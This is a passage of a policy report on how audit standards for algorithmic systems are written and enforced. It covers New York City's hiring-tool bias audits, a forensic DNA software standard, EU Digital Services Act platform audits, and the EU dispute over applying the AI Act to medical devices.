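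The DNA standard counts partly against this proposal, because words such as "sufficient" resemble principles and let laboratories do very little. But it also supports the proposal, because the laboratories had no board to tell them whether one four-person sample was enough. How strict a principle is depends on the body that interprets it. Frequent revisions to the method also make it hard for a buyer to compare this year's audit with last year's. The board could reduce this problem by numbering its versions and asking auditors to repeat a few core tests unchanged.

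A board could also fall under the influence of the companies it oversees. Manheim and colleagues want industry to take part, but they admit that a board alone would not prevent regulatory capture. The board's discretion might make capture harder to notice, since a lenient answer to one company attracts less attention than a lenient published rule. Publishing every answer with its reasons would help.

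### Processes and outcomes

Schiff distinguishes standards that prescribe a process from those that prescribe an outcome. For triage, a process standard might require a hospital to review missed emergencies every month, while an outcome standard might require it to miss no more than 5% of emergencies.

| | Process standard | Outcome standard |
|---|---|---|
| Main strength | An auditor can easily check whether staff followed the steps | The organisation can choose how to reach the target |
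| Main weakness | Staff may follow the steps without improving anything | The target may be hard to measure or easy to game |
| Use in other fields | Often needs little change | Usually needs a new threshold |

The criterion audit for hiring focuses more on process than on outcomes. Its main criteria require a company to calculate and disclose the disparate impact ratio, but none sets a minimum ratio. A company could apparently meet them while selecting one group far less often than another.

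Outcome standards fail in other ways. A hospital could reach 100% sensitivity by marking every patient as urgent, so a limit on missed cases also requires a limit on false alarms. Manheim and colleagues warn that a numerical limit can become a target, because a company saves money by improving its system just enough to pass. If the test questions are public, developers may also train a model on them, deliberately or not.

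Many standards combine measurable thresholds with process requirements, and the right balance depends partly on the field. A hospital can verify the outcomes of triage, so a threshold makes sense there. For benefit checks, a standard would have to require random checks before setting a limit on missed errors. For illustrations, the best available requirements may be a process, such as consulting people from the cultures shown, and a measurable limit on copying.

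### Who chooses the threshold

In the invented example, the low cut-off finds 35 more urgent patients or faulty claims than the high one, but it also wrongly flags 153 more people, or about four for each extra case. An auditor can calculate that ratio, but deciding whether it is acceptable requires judging how much the errors harm people.

NTIA doubts that technical standards bodies are equipped to settle such disputes. It accepts standards that measure a risk without setting a limit, because they go out of date more slowly. But the public can't assume that a system that complies with such a standard is acceptably safe, so a law or regulator has to set the limit. Schiff worries that legislators instead delegate these choices to relatively opaque technical bodies, some of which industry has captured.

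Respondents to NTIA's consultation also called industry's dominance a weakness of standard-setting in general. Membership rules and prices help explain this. Outsiders could not read at least one draft standard without joining an international standards organisation or going through its national member. But NTIA gives no figures on sector committees, so the evidence doesn't show whether companies dominate them more than general ones. In a small field, most experts may work for a few vendors or their customers, but large technology companies may be the only members of a general committee who can afford to send staff to every meeting.

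The DNA standard shows how a small group can shape an audit even under formal rules on balance and consensus. Its drafters wanted the results to satisfy the laboratories' "customers", a term the researchers take to mean those who pay for the work, such as prosecutors, although defendants have at least as much at stake. Some of the reports also carried the software developer's copyright notice, which suggests that the developer did some or all of the testing.

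It would be safer to separate measuring errors from deciding how many to allow. Technical experts can specify how to measure missed emergencies and what effect each cut-off would have. A regulator answerable to the public can then choose the limit, after hearing from patients as well as hospitals and vendors. For benefit checks, the regulator should also hear from claimants. The decision would still be political, but it would be clear who made it.

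Even a well-chosen threshold achieves little if companies can look for a lenient auditor. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* calls this "opinion shopping" and reports few safeguards against it in AI auditing. A common accreditation scheme could set rules on independence and evidence that apply to all auditors, and add specialist qualifications for each field.

### Uses between sectors

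Suppose the welfare agency starts using its model to read doctors' letters and estimate whether claimants are fit for work. A benefits profile might cover wrongful refusals but not errors in interpreting symptoms, while a medical profile might cover those errors but not the loss of income that follows. If each committee leaves the case to the other, neither profile protects the claimant.

A common standard deals with this best because it applies in every sector. It can at least require the agency to map the decisions, test the model and record who is responsible, but it can't supply the missing threshold. The agency could apply the relevant parts of both profiles, though this would cost more and might create conflicts. If no profile fits, the agency could publish and justify a threshold before testing, so that it can't choose one to suit the results. A standing board could settle disputes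 and turn repeated cases into a new profile.

The Eticas taxonomy includes a visible empty entry wherever its auditors recognise a way for harm to occur but have no test for it yet. One such entry is the leaking of one customer's data to another. A standards body could publish a similar list of uses for which no sector has set a threshold.

### Models without a single purpose

Auditors can't choose a profile for a general-purpose model before someone puts it to use. Manheim and colleagues suggest that such a model may have to meet the requirements of every field in which people might rely on it. Such a rule would discourage developers from using a disclaimer to escape responsibility, but it would be hard to apply. A triage threshold, for example, depends on the hospital's patients, instructions and nurses, none of which the developer can test in advance. New uses would also keep adding requirements.

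In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose auditing the developer as a whole. They focus on companies whose general-purpose models are at most a year behind the most capable ones. Outside auditors with access to confidential information would verify the company's claims and check its practices against relevant standards. The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and wider social effects such as addiction to AI.

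The proposal has four "AI Assurance Levels", which describe how much confidence an audit provides, not how safe the system is. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

| Level | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1 | The best current practice, recommended as a baseline for all frontier developers |
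| 2 | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| 3 and 4 | Not yet technically or organisationally feasible |

These levels could apply in every field, because they concern the strength of the evidence. Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would be modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of public companies.

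Auditing the developer is efficient, since correcting a fault in the model may improve thousands of products built on it. But Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that high-risk settings also need sector-specific risk management and assessments of each deployment, so their proposal would supplement these measures. It does not cover companies that only deploy someone else's model, and only part of it applies to models whose weights anyone can download. A hospital that runs a downloaded model might have no developer's audit to rely on. Many of the contributors also have an interest in more auditing because they work for organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that assess AI companies.

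For the invented model, this would mean one audit of the developer and a separate audit of each use. The developer's auditor would examine training, security and general safeguards, and the hospital's auditor would examine missed emergencies and nurses' responses. The hospital can't audit its use properly if the developer changes the model without notice. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the conditions under which their findings hold, and that the findings lapse when those conditions change. A developer would therefore have to tell its customers about significant updates, and the hospital would have to repeat its triage tests even if the developer's audit were still valid.

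## What happens when a rule fixes the test

Auditors already work under rules that differ greatly in how much they prescribe. New York City's hiring law gives them a formula, and an American standard for DNA software gives them a list of topics to cover. The EU's Digital Services Act sets out legal duties and leaves auditors to work out how to test each one. Researchers have examined audits produced under all three.

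### New York City's formula

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the law prohibits employers from using such a tool unless an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

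The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The impact ratio is the disparate impact ratio with the highest-rated group as the reference.

The rate is the share of the group that the tool selects or, if the tool gives scores, the share that scores above the median for everyone in the data. For example, if a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 40% ÷ 50%, or 0.8.

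The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules also don't specify how the auditor gets access to the tool, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it.

### Employers decide whether the law applies

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same program and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether its use meets the definition, and outsiders can't see how much weight a recruiter gives to a score.

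In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) asked 155 students to search for audits and notices as a job seeker might. In October and November 2023, the students examined 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The team found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both.

These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. An employer for which the students found no audit may not use such a tool, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or may have posted the report where it was too hard to find. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their follow-up questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, and the students didn't apply for jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers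 sent only to applicants.

Employers also have a reason to keep bad results private, because a low ratio could help someone sue them for discrimination. Auditors interviewed for a companion study described clients who had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, the four-fifths benchmark. This could mean that most tools treat groups similarly, but selective publication would produce the same pattern.

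### What 116 audits could hide

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all the audits they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. Of these audits, 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier result because one audit can contain dozens of ratios, and a single ratio below 0.8 puts the audit in the 53%.

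Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits were missing this information for some of them. The law requires auditors to report how many people they left out, but not how those people could change the result. Gerchick and colleagues calculated the possible range for each group by supposing that everyone with missing information belonged to it:

- lowest possible rate = selected ÷ (applicants + unknown)
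- highest possible rate = (selected + unknown) ÷ (applicants + unknown)

Suppose 20 people of unknown sex also applied in the example above. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's rate would be 40 ÷ 120, or 33%. If the tool selected them all, the rate would be 60 ÷ 120, or 50%. With the men's rate still at 50%, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.67 to 1.0.

By this method, 70% of the published ratios could really be below 0.8. The researchers accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to a single group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the other applicants, the figure fell to 28%.

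The law also lets an auditor combine data from several employers that use the same tool. Combining them can hide a disparity at each one, as in this invented example:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Employer B | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Combined | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.00 |

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) reports that the city's own worked example appears to merge all the data. The paper recommends measuring each position separately. An employer may also publish an audit that includes little or none of its own data.

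When there is too little real data, auditors may use "test data", which the law defines only as data that is not historical. About 16% of the reports used test data. One audit used randomly generated scores, and another used test data that gave every group the same selection rate. Neither audit can show how the tool treats real applicants.

The median rule creates a different problem because it prescribes a cut-off that employers might not use. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. An auditor who follows the rule would report an impact ratio of 1.0, or perfect equality. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 candidates, and 16 of them are men, the selection rate is 4% for women and 16% for men, a ratio of 0.25.

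Nearly every audit covered only the required groups, sex and race or ethnicity, although employers might also discriminate by age, disability or pregnancy. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, which often removed Indigenous applicants from the results. This avoids unreliable figures for tiny groups, but the audits may never show how a tool treats them.

### One fault or seventeen

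The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the results:

- DCWP had reviewed 32 published audits and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and identified at least 17 potential cases.
- The city relied on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to its 311 hotline about hiring tools never reached DCWP.
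- DCWP's reviewers had neither used the department's own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office.

The Comptroller called the enforcement system "ineffective". The department agreed to most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of tools. Interviews and demonstrations could help with null compliance because an inspector can ask to see how recruiters use a score.

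Enforcement may now become stricter. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026), the law firm WilmerHale told clients to expect more aggressive action from DCWP, which had gained funding and staff. This is weak evidence that more employers will face penalties over hiring tools, because it is a forecast from a firm that sells legal advice and it concerns the department as a whole.

### One model, different verdicts

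A rule that didn't name a measure would let the auditor or the client choose a favourable one. Galdon Clavell and colleagues show how much this choice matters. They trained a model on the Adult Census Income dataset, a collection of American records from 1994, to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. They then applied New York's formula and the measures in two open-source toolkits, AI Fairness 360 and Aequitas.

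These are some of the toolkits' verdicts on the training data, where "selected" means that the model predicted a high income:

| Measure | By sex | By race |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in selection rates | 15.8 points: bias | 7.2 points: no bias |
| Ratio of selection rates | 0.35: bias | 0.64: bias |
| Difference in sensitivity | 5.2 points: no bias | 1.2 points: no bias |
| Ratio of false positive rates | 0.33: bias | 0.70: bias |

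The top two results for race come from the same predictions. They imply that the model selected about 20% of white people and 13% of others. The toolkit accepts the difference between these rates, but their ratio is well below 0.8. A rule that only required auditors to "compare selection rates" would therefore not determine whether the model passes.

On a separate part of the data, New York's formula gave ratios of 0.365 for women, 0.614 for non-white people and 0.258 for non-white women. The lower ratio for non-white women supports the law's requirement to examine combinations of groups. (The study also gives a race ratio of 0.369 for the training data, but this contradicts the toolkits' 0.64 and is probably a mistake.) The study labels all these ratios "bias" based on the four-fifths benchmark, not the law.

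Two of the three researchers work for Eticas.ai, and its method was one of those they compared. They also found that white people and men were overrepresented in the dataset relative to census figures, but the records date from 1994 and the census was much later. The conflict between the measures doesn't depend on the census comparison.

### What DNA laboratories could leave undone

The American DNA standard, ASB 018, leaves more choices to auditors. It covers software that produces a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the DNA evidence fits one explanation than another. The two explanations might be that the suspect contributed to the sample and that a stranger did.

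A laboratory's limits on the software's use can decide whether a jury hears the evidence. In two federal cases, courts excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had tested. A judge has no such limits to apply if the laboratory hasn't set any.

*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* analysed five reports, totalling more than 280 pages, that four laboratories wrote between 2016 and 2024 about STRmix, one of the two leading programs. The researchers treated every instruction containing "shall" as a requirement and looked for a passage in each report that could satisfy it. They then compared the laboratories' work with the standard's apparent aims. STRmix's makers say that 91 American laboratories use the program, but the public repository held only these five reports, so other laboratories may do better or worse.

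The reports could count as compliant partly because the standard separates requirements that belong together. It requires laboratories to address accuracy and, elsewhere, to evaluate the choices analysts enter into the software. A laboratory can satisfy both without measuring how an analyst's wrong choice affects accuracy.

The standard also says test samples should represent real casework, but its requirement mentions only the number of contributors, the proportions of their DNA and the total amount. Its definitions mention degraded DNA and shared genetic variants, but it is unclear whether laboratories must test for them. One laboratory studied degradation with a single sample from one person. Another didn't specifically test mixtures of DNA from relatives, which are more likely to produce false matches.

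When the software made errors, the reports tended to explain them away. One described false positives as "not a failure of STRmix". Another said trained analysts would recognise and correct certain errors, but the laboratory hadn't tested whether they could.

The researchers recommend more detail in three places:

- **Who does the work.** The standard should specify which tests a laboratory has to do itself, so that it can't leave them to the software's developer.
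- **The minimum work.** A requirement to "address" precision allowed one laboratory to rely partly on tests of an earlier version of the software. The standard should name the least that a laboratory must do.
- **The steps in between.** Nobody can check whether the test samples match a laboratory's intended casework unless the laboratory first writes down what that casework is.

They allow the error limit and the samples to vary between laboratories. A laboratory that never analyses five-person mixtures would not have to test them, but it would have to declare its range. It would also have to state acceptable error rates precisely enough for the results to show whether it had met them. A laboratory could still choose a lax limit, but a defence lawyer can challenge a published number more easily than the word "high".

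The standard may have so little detail because more would probably require laboratories to change their work. Even reports written before the standard could meet it, so the researchers ask whether its drafters meant to improve practice or to approve what laboratories were already doing.

### Four platforms without a common benchmark

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor must assess whether the company meets its duties under the Act, which include protecting minors and reducing risks to society. Another EU regulation requires the auditor's evidence to be relevant, sufficient and reliable, but neither text sets a threshold for how much is enough.

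Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, studied the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which covered August 2023 to June 2024. The accounting firm EY audited the first three platforms and KPMG audited TikTok. The researchers compared how the auditors tested the same duties:

| Duty | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the platform recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after a change | Checked that the option existed and was easy to find | Could not establish that the options worked properly throughout the period |
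| Show no ads based on profiling to users known "with reasonable certainty" to be minors | Reported validating the age categories, but gave no accuracy figures | Accepted the age that users stated | Did not examine how TikTok determines age |
| Show no ads targeted using sensitive data, such as health | Checked that advertisers could not select such targeting | Relied on contracts that made others responsible for the data | Tested whether the system blocked forbidden keywords |

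The tests measure different things. A user may easily find a setting that has almost no effect, and an advertiser can reach people with an illness without typing its name. EY also used different tests for different platforms, so the tests don't vary only between firms.

TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG admitted that it lacked evidence, while other platforms received positive ones despite similar difficulties. Solarova and colleagues worry that this rewards auditors for sounding confident. KPMG may simply have followed good practice by refusing to approve what it couldn't verify, in which case the positive conclusions are the problem. The researchers saw only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential parts may contain better evidence.

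The auditors worked under a general international standard for assurance, whose methods come from financial auditing. Auditors using these methods inspect records, interview managers and check that controls work at a particular time. But recommendation systems change constantly, and a company's descriptions of them may be wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite earlier research in which TikTok explained 34% of the videos shown to some accounts by stating that the user had commented on similar videos, although those accounts had never commented on anything.

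### A test with simulated teenagers

Solarova and colleagues propose adding tests with automated accounts, and outline one for advertising to minors:

1. Create accounts for minors aged 14 to 17 and adults aged 18 to 25, with the same mix of interests, sexes and locations.
2. Have each account search for and watch videos about its assigned interest, such as gaming.
3. Run the accounts for up to an hour a day for 20 days.
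4. Count the ads related to each account's interest.
5. If minors do not see significantly fewer of these ads than adults, conclude that the platform profiles minors.

They have not run this test. A common test would make platforms easier to compare, and auditors could repeat it after an update. But the last step is unsound. With too few accounts, even a large difference might not be statistically significant, and the auditor would wrongly accuse the platform. A platform could also pass while profiling some minors, which the Act forbids. And an ad for a game might appear because of the video beside it, without any profiling.

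A better test would give the simulated minors different viewing histories, then show them all the same videos. If their ads still matched their old interests, the platform would probably be using those histories. If EU officials had written the original test into law, every auditor would have had to repeat the same mistake. Officials should therefore try a test on several platforms before making it compulsory.

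### What more detail could have fixed

| Failure | Main cause | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring audits use the median even when employers use another cut-off | Too much detail | Test the cut-off in actual use |
| Hiring audits use random or artificial data | Too little detail | Define acceptable test data |
| DNA laboratories set no clear limits | Too little detail | Require limits before testing |
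| Platform auditors test the same duty differently | Too little detail | Require a few common tests |
| DCWP overlooked faults in published audits | Weak enforcement | Train reviewers and check their work |
| Complaints did not reach DCWP | Weak enforcement | Fix and test the hotline |

The median rule is the only detailed instruction that clearly made the result worse when followed. The effect of the short list of groups is less clear, because auditors were free to add age or disability but rarely did. If a legislature wants auditors to cover a group, it should name that group.

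Null compliance has more than one cause. The definition of a covered tool is already detailed, but it depends on facts that only the employer knows. A law could require every employer to declare which hiring tools it uses and why it considers any of them exempt. Employers that fear lawsuits would still have a reason to give misleading answers, so the city would also need to inspect some employers.

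Better wording would not remove an auditor's financial interest either. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms choose and pay the firms that audit them. A required test would make it harder for those firms to choose an easy one, but they would still have to report bad results about the client paying them.

Detail also makes enforcement easier. Under New York's formula, no impact ratio can be higher than 1, because the auditor divides by the highest rate. Yet Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio above 1 in 54% of the audits, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups to include when choosing the highest rate. A city official could find these cases with a spreadsheet, but couldn't run a similar check on a DNA report that describes the software's sensitivity only as "high".

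## The European dispute over medical devices

In the European Union, most medical devices that contain AI will have to comply with both device law, which applies only to medical products, and the AI Act, whose requirements for high-risk systems are the same for a tumour detector as for a hiring program. EU lawmakers have been arguing since December 2025 over whether devices should stay under both. They have no practical experience to draw on, because the AI Act's main duties for devices don't start until August 2028, but the proposals are specific enough to compare duty by duty.

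### Sections A and B

EU device law consists of the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) and a parallel regulation, the IVDR, for tests on samples such as blood. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, an AI system counts as high-risk under the AI Act if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, under one of the laws listed in the Act's Annex I, which include both regulations, and that law requires a third-party conformity assessment. Diagnostic software usually needs a notified body's approval and so counts as high-risk. Some simple devices are not high-risk because manufacturers may certify them themselves.

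Annex I of the AI Act has two sections. Medical device law is in Section A, so the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly, on top of the sector's own rules. Section B lists the laws on cars, aircraft and some other products, for which the requirements apply only once they are written into the sector's rules. A product under Section B can therefore be classed as high-risk without having to meet any of the requirements. Health Action International's campaign brief *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objects to moving devices to Section B for this reason.

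### One tool under each arrangement

Suppose a company wants to sell a program that marks suspected tumours on mammograms. A notified body would examine the program before sale under either arrangement, but would have to look for different things under each.

| | Section A (current law) | Section B (as the Commission proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Device law and the AI Act | Device law, plus any AI requirements the Commission adds later |
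| Clinical evidence | Does the program find tumours safely and reliably? | The same |
| Training data | Did the company examine the data for bias? | No separate question |
| Radiologists | Does the design help them oversee the program and resist wrong advice? | Has the company reduced the risk of user error? |
| Documents | One set, covering both laws | One set, covering device law |
| The hospital | Has its own duties as a deployer | Has no high-risk duties under the AI Act |

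The Commission could restore some or all of the missing requirements through later legal acts, but it had proposed none when the Petrie-Flom Center's *Simplification or Back to Square One?* described the plan. Sebastian Fischer of the testing company TÜV SÜD reads the proposal more generously, saying that the AI Act's requirements would effectively move into device law (Al-Faruque, 2026, *EU Commission MDR/IVDR includes changes to medical device software classification*). That would be true only if the Commission adopted such acts.

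Manufacturers often describe Section A as double regulation. In *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, Olbrechts (2026), a director at the trade association MedTech Europe, gives the example of software that helps pathologists detect cancer. Its maker must already prove clinical validity and monitor the product after sale. Olbrechts argues that a separate procedure for the AI component would repeat this work without making patients safer.

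But under Section A, the notified body checks the AI Act's requirements as part of the device assessment, so manufacturers don't need a separate procedure. CPME's *The AI Act must keep regulating AI-embedded medical devices* (2026), an open letter from doctors, hospitals, pharmacists and consumer groups, lists the other ways the Act already combines the two systems. Manufacturers prepare one set of technical documents and sign one declaration of conformity. They report serious incidents that affect health through the existing device system.

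The extra burden therefore comes mostly from the content of the assessment. The company has more to prove, and the notified body needs staff who understand AI. Olbrechts concedes that not all notified bodies have these skills today. The notified bodies would need them under Section B too, if the requirements still applied after the move.

### General standards for quality and risk

The AI Act sets broad requirements and leaves much of the detail to standards. EN 18286:2026, which the European standards bodies adopted in July 2026, covers quality management, meaning the procedures a company uses to design, test and monitor its products. It is a general standard, so a company that makes both mammography and hiring software could use one set of procedures for both.

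Following a standard can give a company a "presumption of conformity": authorities assume that the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless there is evidence to the contrary. The presumption applies only after the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal, even if the standards bodies have already adopted it. Until then, a company that follows the standard still has to show by other means that it complies.

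Another general standard, prEN 18228 on risk management, is still a draft. Device makers already manage risk, usually under ISO 14971, an international standard that covers harm to health, property and the environment. The AI Act also requires them to consider fundamental rights. A general standard can therefore prompt a device maker to look for discrimination that causes no obvious injury. But someone with medical knowledge still has to estimate how much harm a missed tumour would do.

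Neither a quality system nor a risk procedure gives the notified body a limit on how many tumours the program may miss, and the choice between Section A and Section B doesn't set one either.

A company that makes only medical devices gains less from a general quality standard, because it normally has a quality system under ISO 13485, the device industry's own standard. Taylor Wessing advises such companies to add the AI requirements to that system instead of building a second one. If devices moved to Section B, the AI Act's standards would no longer give device makers a presumption of conformity with any of their legal obligations. The EU would then need to adapt the standards for device law or write new ones.

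### The AI omnibus

The Commission had two proposals under negotiation at the same time. Its digital department wanted to simplify the AI Act through an amending law, the AI omnibus, which would delay the high-risk duties but keep devices under them. Its health department wanted to revise device law and move devices to Section B. The Petrie-Flom Center points out that the health department's proposal would remove much of what the digital department was trying to simplify.

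| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 December 2025 | The Commission proposes moving devices to Section B in its revision of device law |
| March 2026 | Parliament backs the move in its position on the AI omnibus |
| 7 May 2026 | Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agree to keep devices in Section A |
| 16 June 2026 | Parliament adopts the omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions |
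| 3 December 2026 | Parliament's health committee votes on the device revision |
| 8 December 2026 | Health ministers agree on the Council's position on the device revision |

Parliament's version of the move differed from the Commission's. According to Olbrechts, Parliament wanted to keep the AI Act's safeguards by having notified bodies check them during the device assessment. Health Action International replied that copying the safeguards into device law would not close the gap. Olbrechts conceded that the plan could create a period in which neither law clearly applied, and asked the Commission to write the AI requirements into device law with fixed starting dates.

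The Council wanted both laws to apply in parallel, and its position prevailed, but machinery makers got the exemption that device makers had asked for. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary of the adopted text, explains that AI in machinery must comply only with the sector's safety rules, which must provide an equivalent level of protection. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) attributes the exemption to sustained pressure from Germany. MedTech Europe was on the losing side, but if its account is right, the difference in treatment is poor evidence that machinery law handles AI better than device law does.

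The omnibus also delayed the high-risk duties to allow time for standards and guidance. They apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, including medical devices. For devices, the delay is one year.

Device makers also gained two concessions. An AI feature that only assists users or improves performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure could endanger health or safety. The Commission may also limit particular AI Act requirements where device law already imposes equivalent ones. Until it does, manufacturers must meet both sets of requirements.

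### The revision of device law

The May agreement did not settle the question for long. The Council of the European Union had insisted on parallel rules, but less than a month later its progress report of 5 June, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), recorded that several member states supported limiting the AI Act's application to devices. Some wanted changes to the powers that would let the Commission set AI requirements for the sector.

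Opinion in Parliament also depended on who was negotiating. The internal market committee helped draft the March amendments that would have moved devices to Section B. By July, according to CPME, the same committee's draft opinion on the device revision rejected the move. But the health committee is in charge of the revision, and it voted on 3 December.

The committee appears to have kept the exemption. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee's changes "largely retain the original proposal". On the day of the vote, the German testing association TÜV-Verband warned that exceptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients.

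Five days later, health ministers reached a political agreement on a compromise drafted by the Irish presidency (Chronicle.lu, *Luxembourg Welcomes Agreement on Medical Device Regulations at EPSCO*, 2026). In *Medizinprodukte*, TÜV-Verband welcomed parts of the ministers' position but criticised it for lowering AI safety requirements. The association opposes the exemption, so its statements are better evidence that both texts weaken the AI rules than of how much they weaken them.

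Neither position is law. In its June report, the Council expected the full Parliament to vote in early 2027. The two institutions must then agree on a text. Until they do, devices remain in Section A. If the exemption takes effect before August 2028, device makers may never have to meet the high-risk duties that the omnibus confirmed.

### Who wants what

MedTech Europe represents manufacturers, who would have less to prove if the requirements disappeared. Its best argument is that nobody can judge an AI component apart from the device. A continuous glucose monitor, for instance, can harm a patient through a faulty sensor, a faulty prediction or a combination of the two, and an assessor has to understand all three. This is a good reason to leave the assessment to device specialists, but Section A already does that.

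MedTech Europe says it wants to keep the AI safeguards and have them assessed under device law. The Commission's proposal does not guarantee this, because it leaves the safeguards to later acts. A manufacturer that takes this position seriously should therefore want the requirements in the revised law itself. The Petrie-Flom Center adds that later acts could force companies into costly redesigns, and that companies that have already invested in reducing bias might have to compete with others that do only the legal minimum.

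The Commission wants device law to remain the main safety framework for medical AI, its policy officer Nada Alkhayat said at the conference Al-Faruque covered. The proposal is part of a programme to make European industry more competitive. The evaluation behind the proposal found that device law had caused unnecessary costs, administrative bottlenecks and delays in patients' access to devices, according to a summary by Amand-Eeckhout (2026) for Parliament's research service.

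Those findings concern device law. The AI Act's high-risk duties had not started, so they could not have caused the delays, but they could lengthen them. The European Commission notes that notified bodies' limited capacity had already put the supply of critical devices at risk, and that the deadlines for moving older devices to the current rules now run to the end of 2027 or 2028. Notified bodies would have to take on the AI checks in the same period. This supports postponing the AI duties, as the omnibus has done, more than permanently exempting devices from them.

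The Commission published an estimate of cost savings but carried out no impact assessment, on the grounds that the main features of device law would not change. It also has an institutional interest in the outcome, because it would decide which AI requirements to bring back. According to the Council's report, member states questioned several of the new powers the revision would give the Commission.

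CPME represents European doctors. Hospital pharmacists, the hospital federation HOPE, two consumer organisations and the digital rights group CDT Europe also signed its letter. Doctors and hospitals want to avoid the consequences of a faulty product. But hospitals would also have to carry out the AI Act's duties for deployers, which would cost them money, so HOPE's support for the rules is more credible. The letter gives no examples of patients device law had failed to protect and no estimate of how many the AI Act would help.

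Testing companies have the clearest financial interest, because manufacturers pay them for assessments, but they also know better than most what manufacturers leave out unless asked. In September, *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*, from the testing companies' association TÜV-Verband, warned against a "Sektor-Exit", the removal of a whole sector from the AI Act. The association also objects to other parts of the revision that would reduce independent checks, and proposes lighter and cheaper testing for manufacturers with a good record.

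### Does device law already cover the AI Act's duties?

MedTech Europe claims that device law already sets rigorous requirements for safety and performance, and that adding the AI Act "does not raise the bar". However, the EU's coordination group for medical devices and its AI Board concluded in joint guidance that device law covers the risks of medical software but does not explicitly address those specific to AI, according to the Petrie-Flom Center. There is still room for argument, since a broad duty to make a device safe may cover risks that the law doesn't mention explicitly.

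The claim is largely correct for quality management, technical documents and incident reporting. Device law already requires all three, which is why the AI Act lets manufacturers combine them with its own requirements.

The AI Act also requires providers to examine their training data for possible bias. Device law requires clinical evidence that fits the intended patients, so a careful notified body could ask the maker of the mammography program for separate results on women with dense breasts. But device law doesn't explicitly require the manufacturer to check whether the training data included enough of these women. If the clinical study also included few of them, good average results could hide poor performance on this group. Device law therefore covers the AI Act's requirement only in part, and how much depends on the notified body.

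The AI Act also goes further than device law on human oversight. Device law requires manufacturers to reduce errors in use and to supply instructions, while the AI Act requires a design that helps users remain aware of automation bias. A radiologist could operate the mammography program as instructed and still accept its wrong answers, as some of the physicians did with a language model. A usability test that checks only whether users press the right buttons would miss this. The Petrie-Flom Center expects that without the AI Act, instructions would still include little about automation bias or about models whose performance changes over time.

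The gap is widest for hospitals. Under the AI Act, a deployer must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority, monitor the system in use and keep its logs. If the deployer controls the inputs, it must also make sure they suit the system's purpose. This duty would apply to a clinic like those in Thailand, where poor lighting spoiled the photographs. Device law mainly covers manufacturers and, as CPME says, has no general equivalent of these duties. National health law may require something similar, but it can vary by country.

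CPME's case is weaker on fundamental rights. The AI Act requires some deployers to assess the impact of stand-alone high-risk systems on fundamental rights, but keeping the mammography program in Section A would not by itself trigger that requirement. The manufacturer would still have to include fundamental rights in its risk management.

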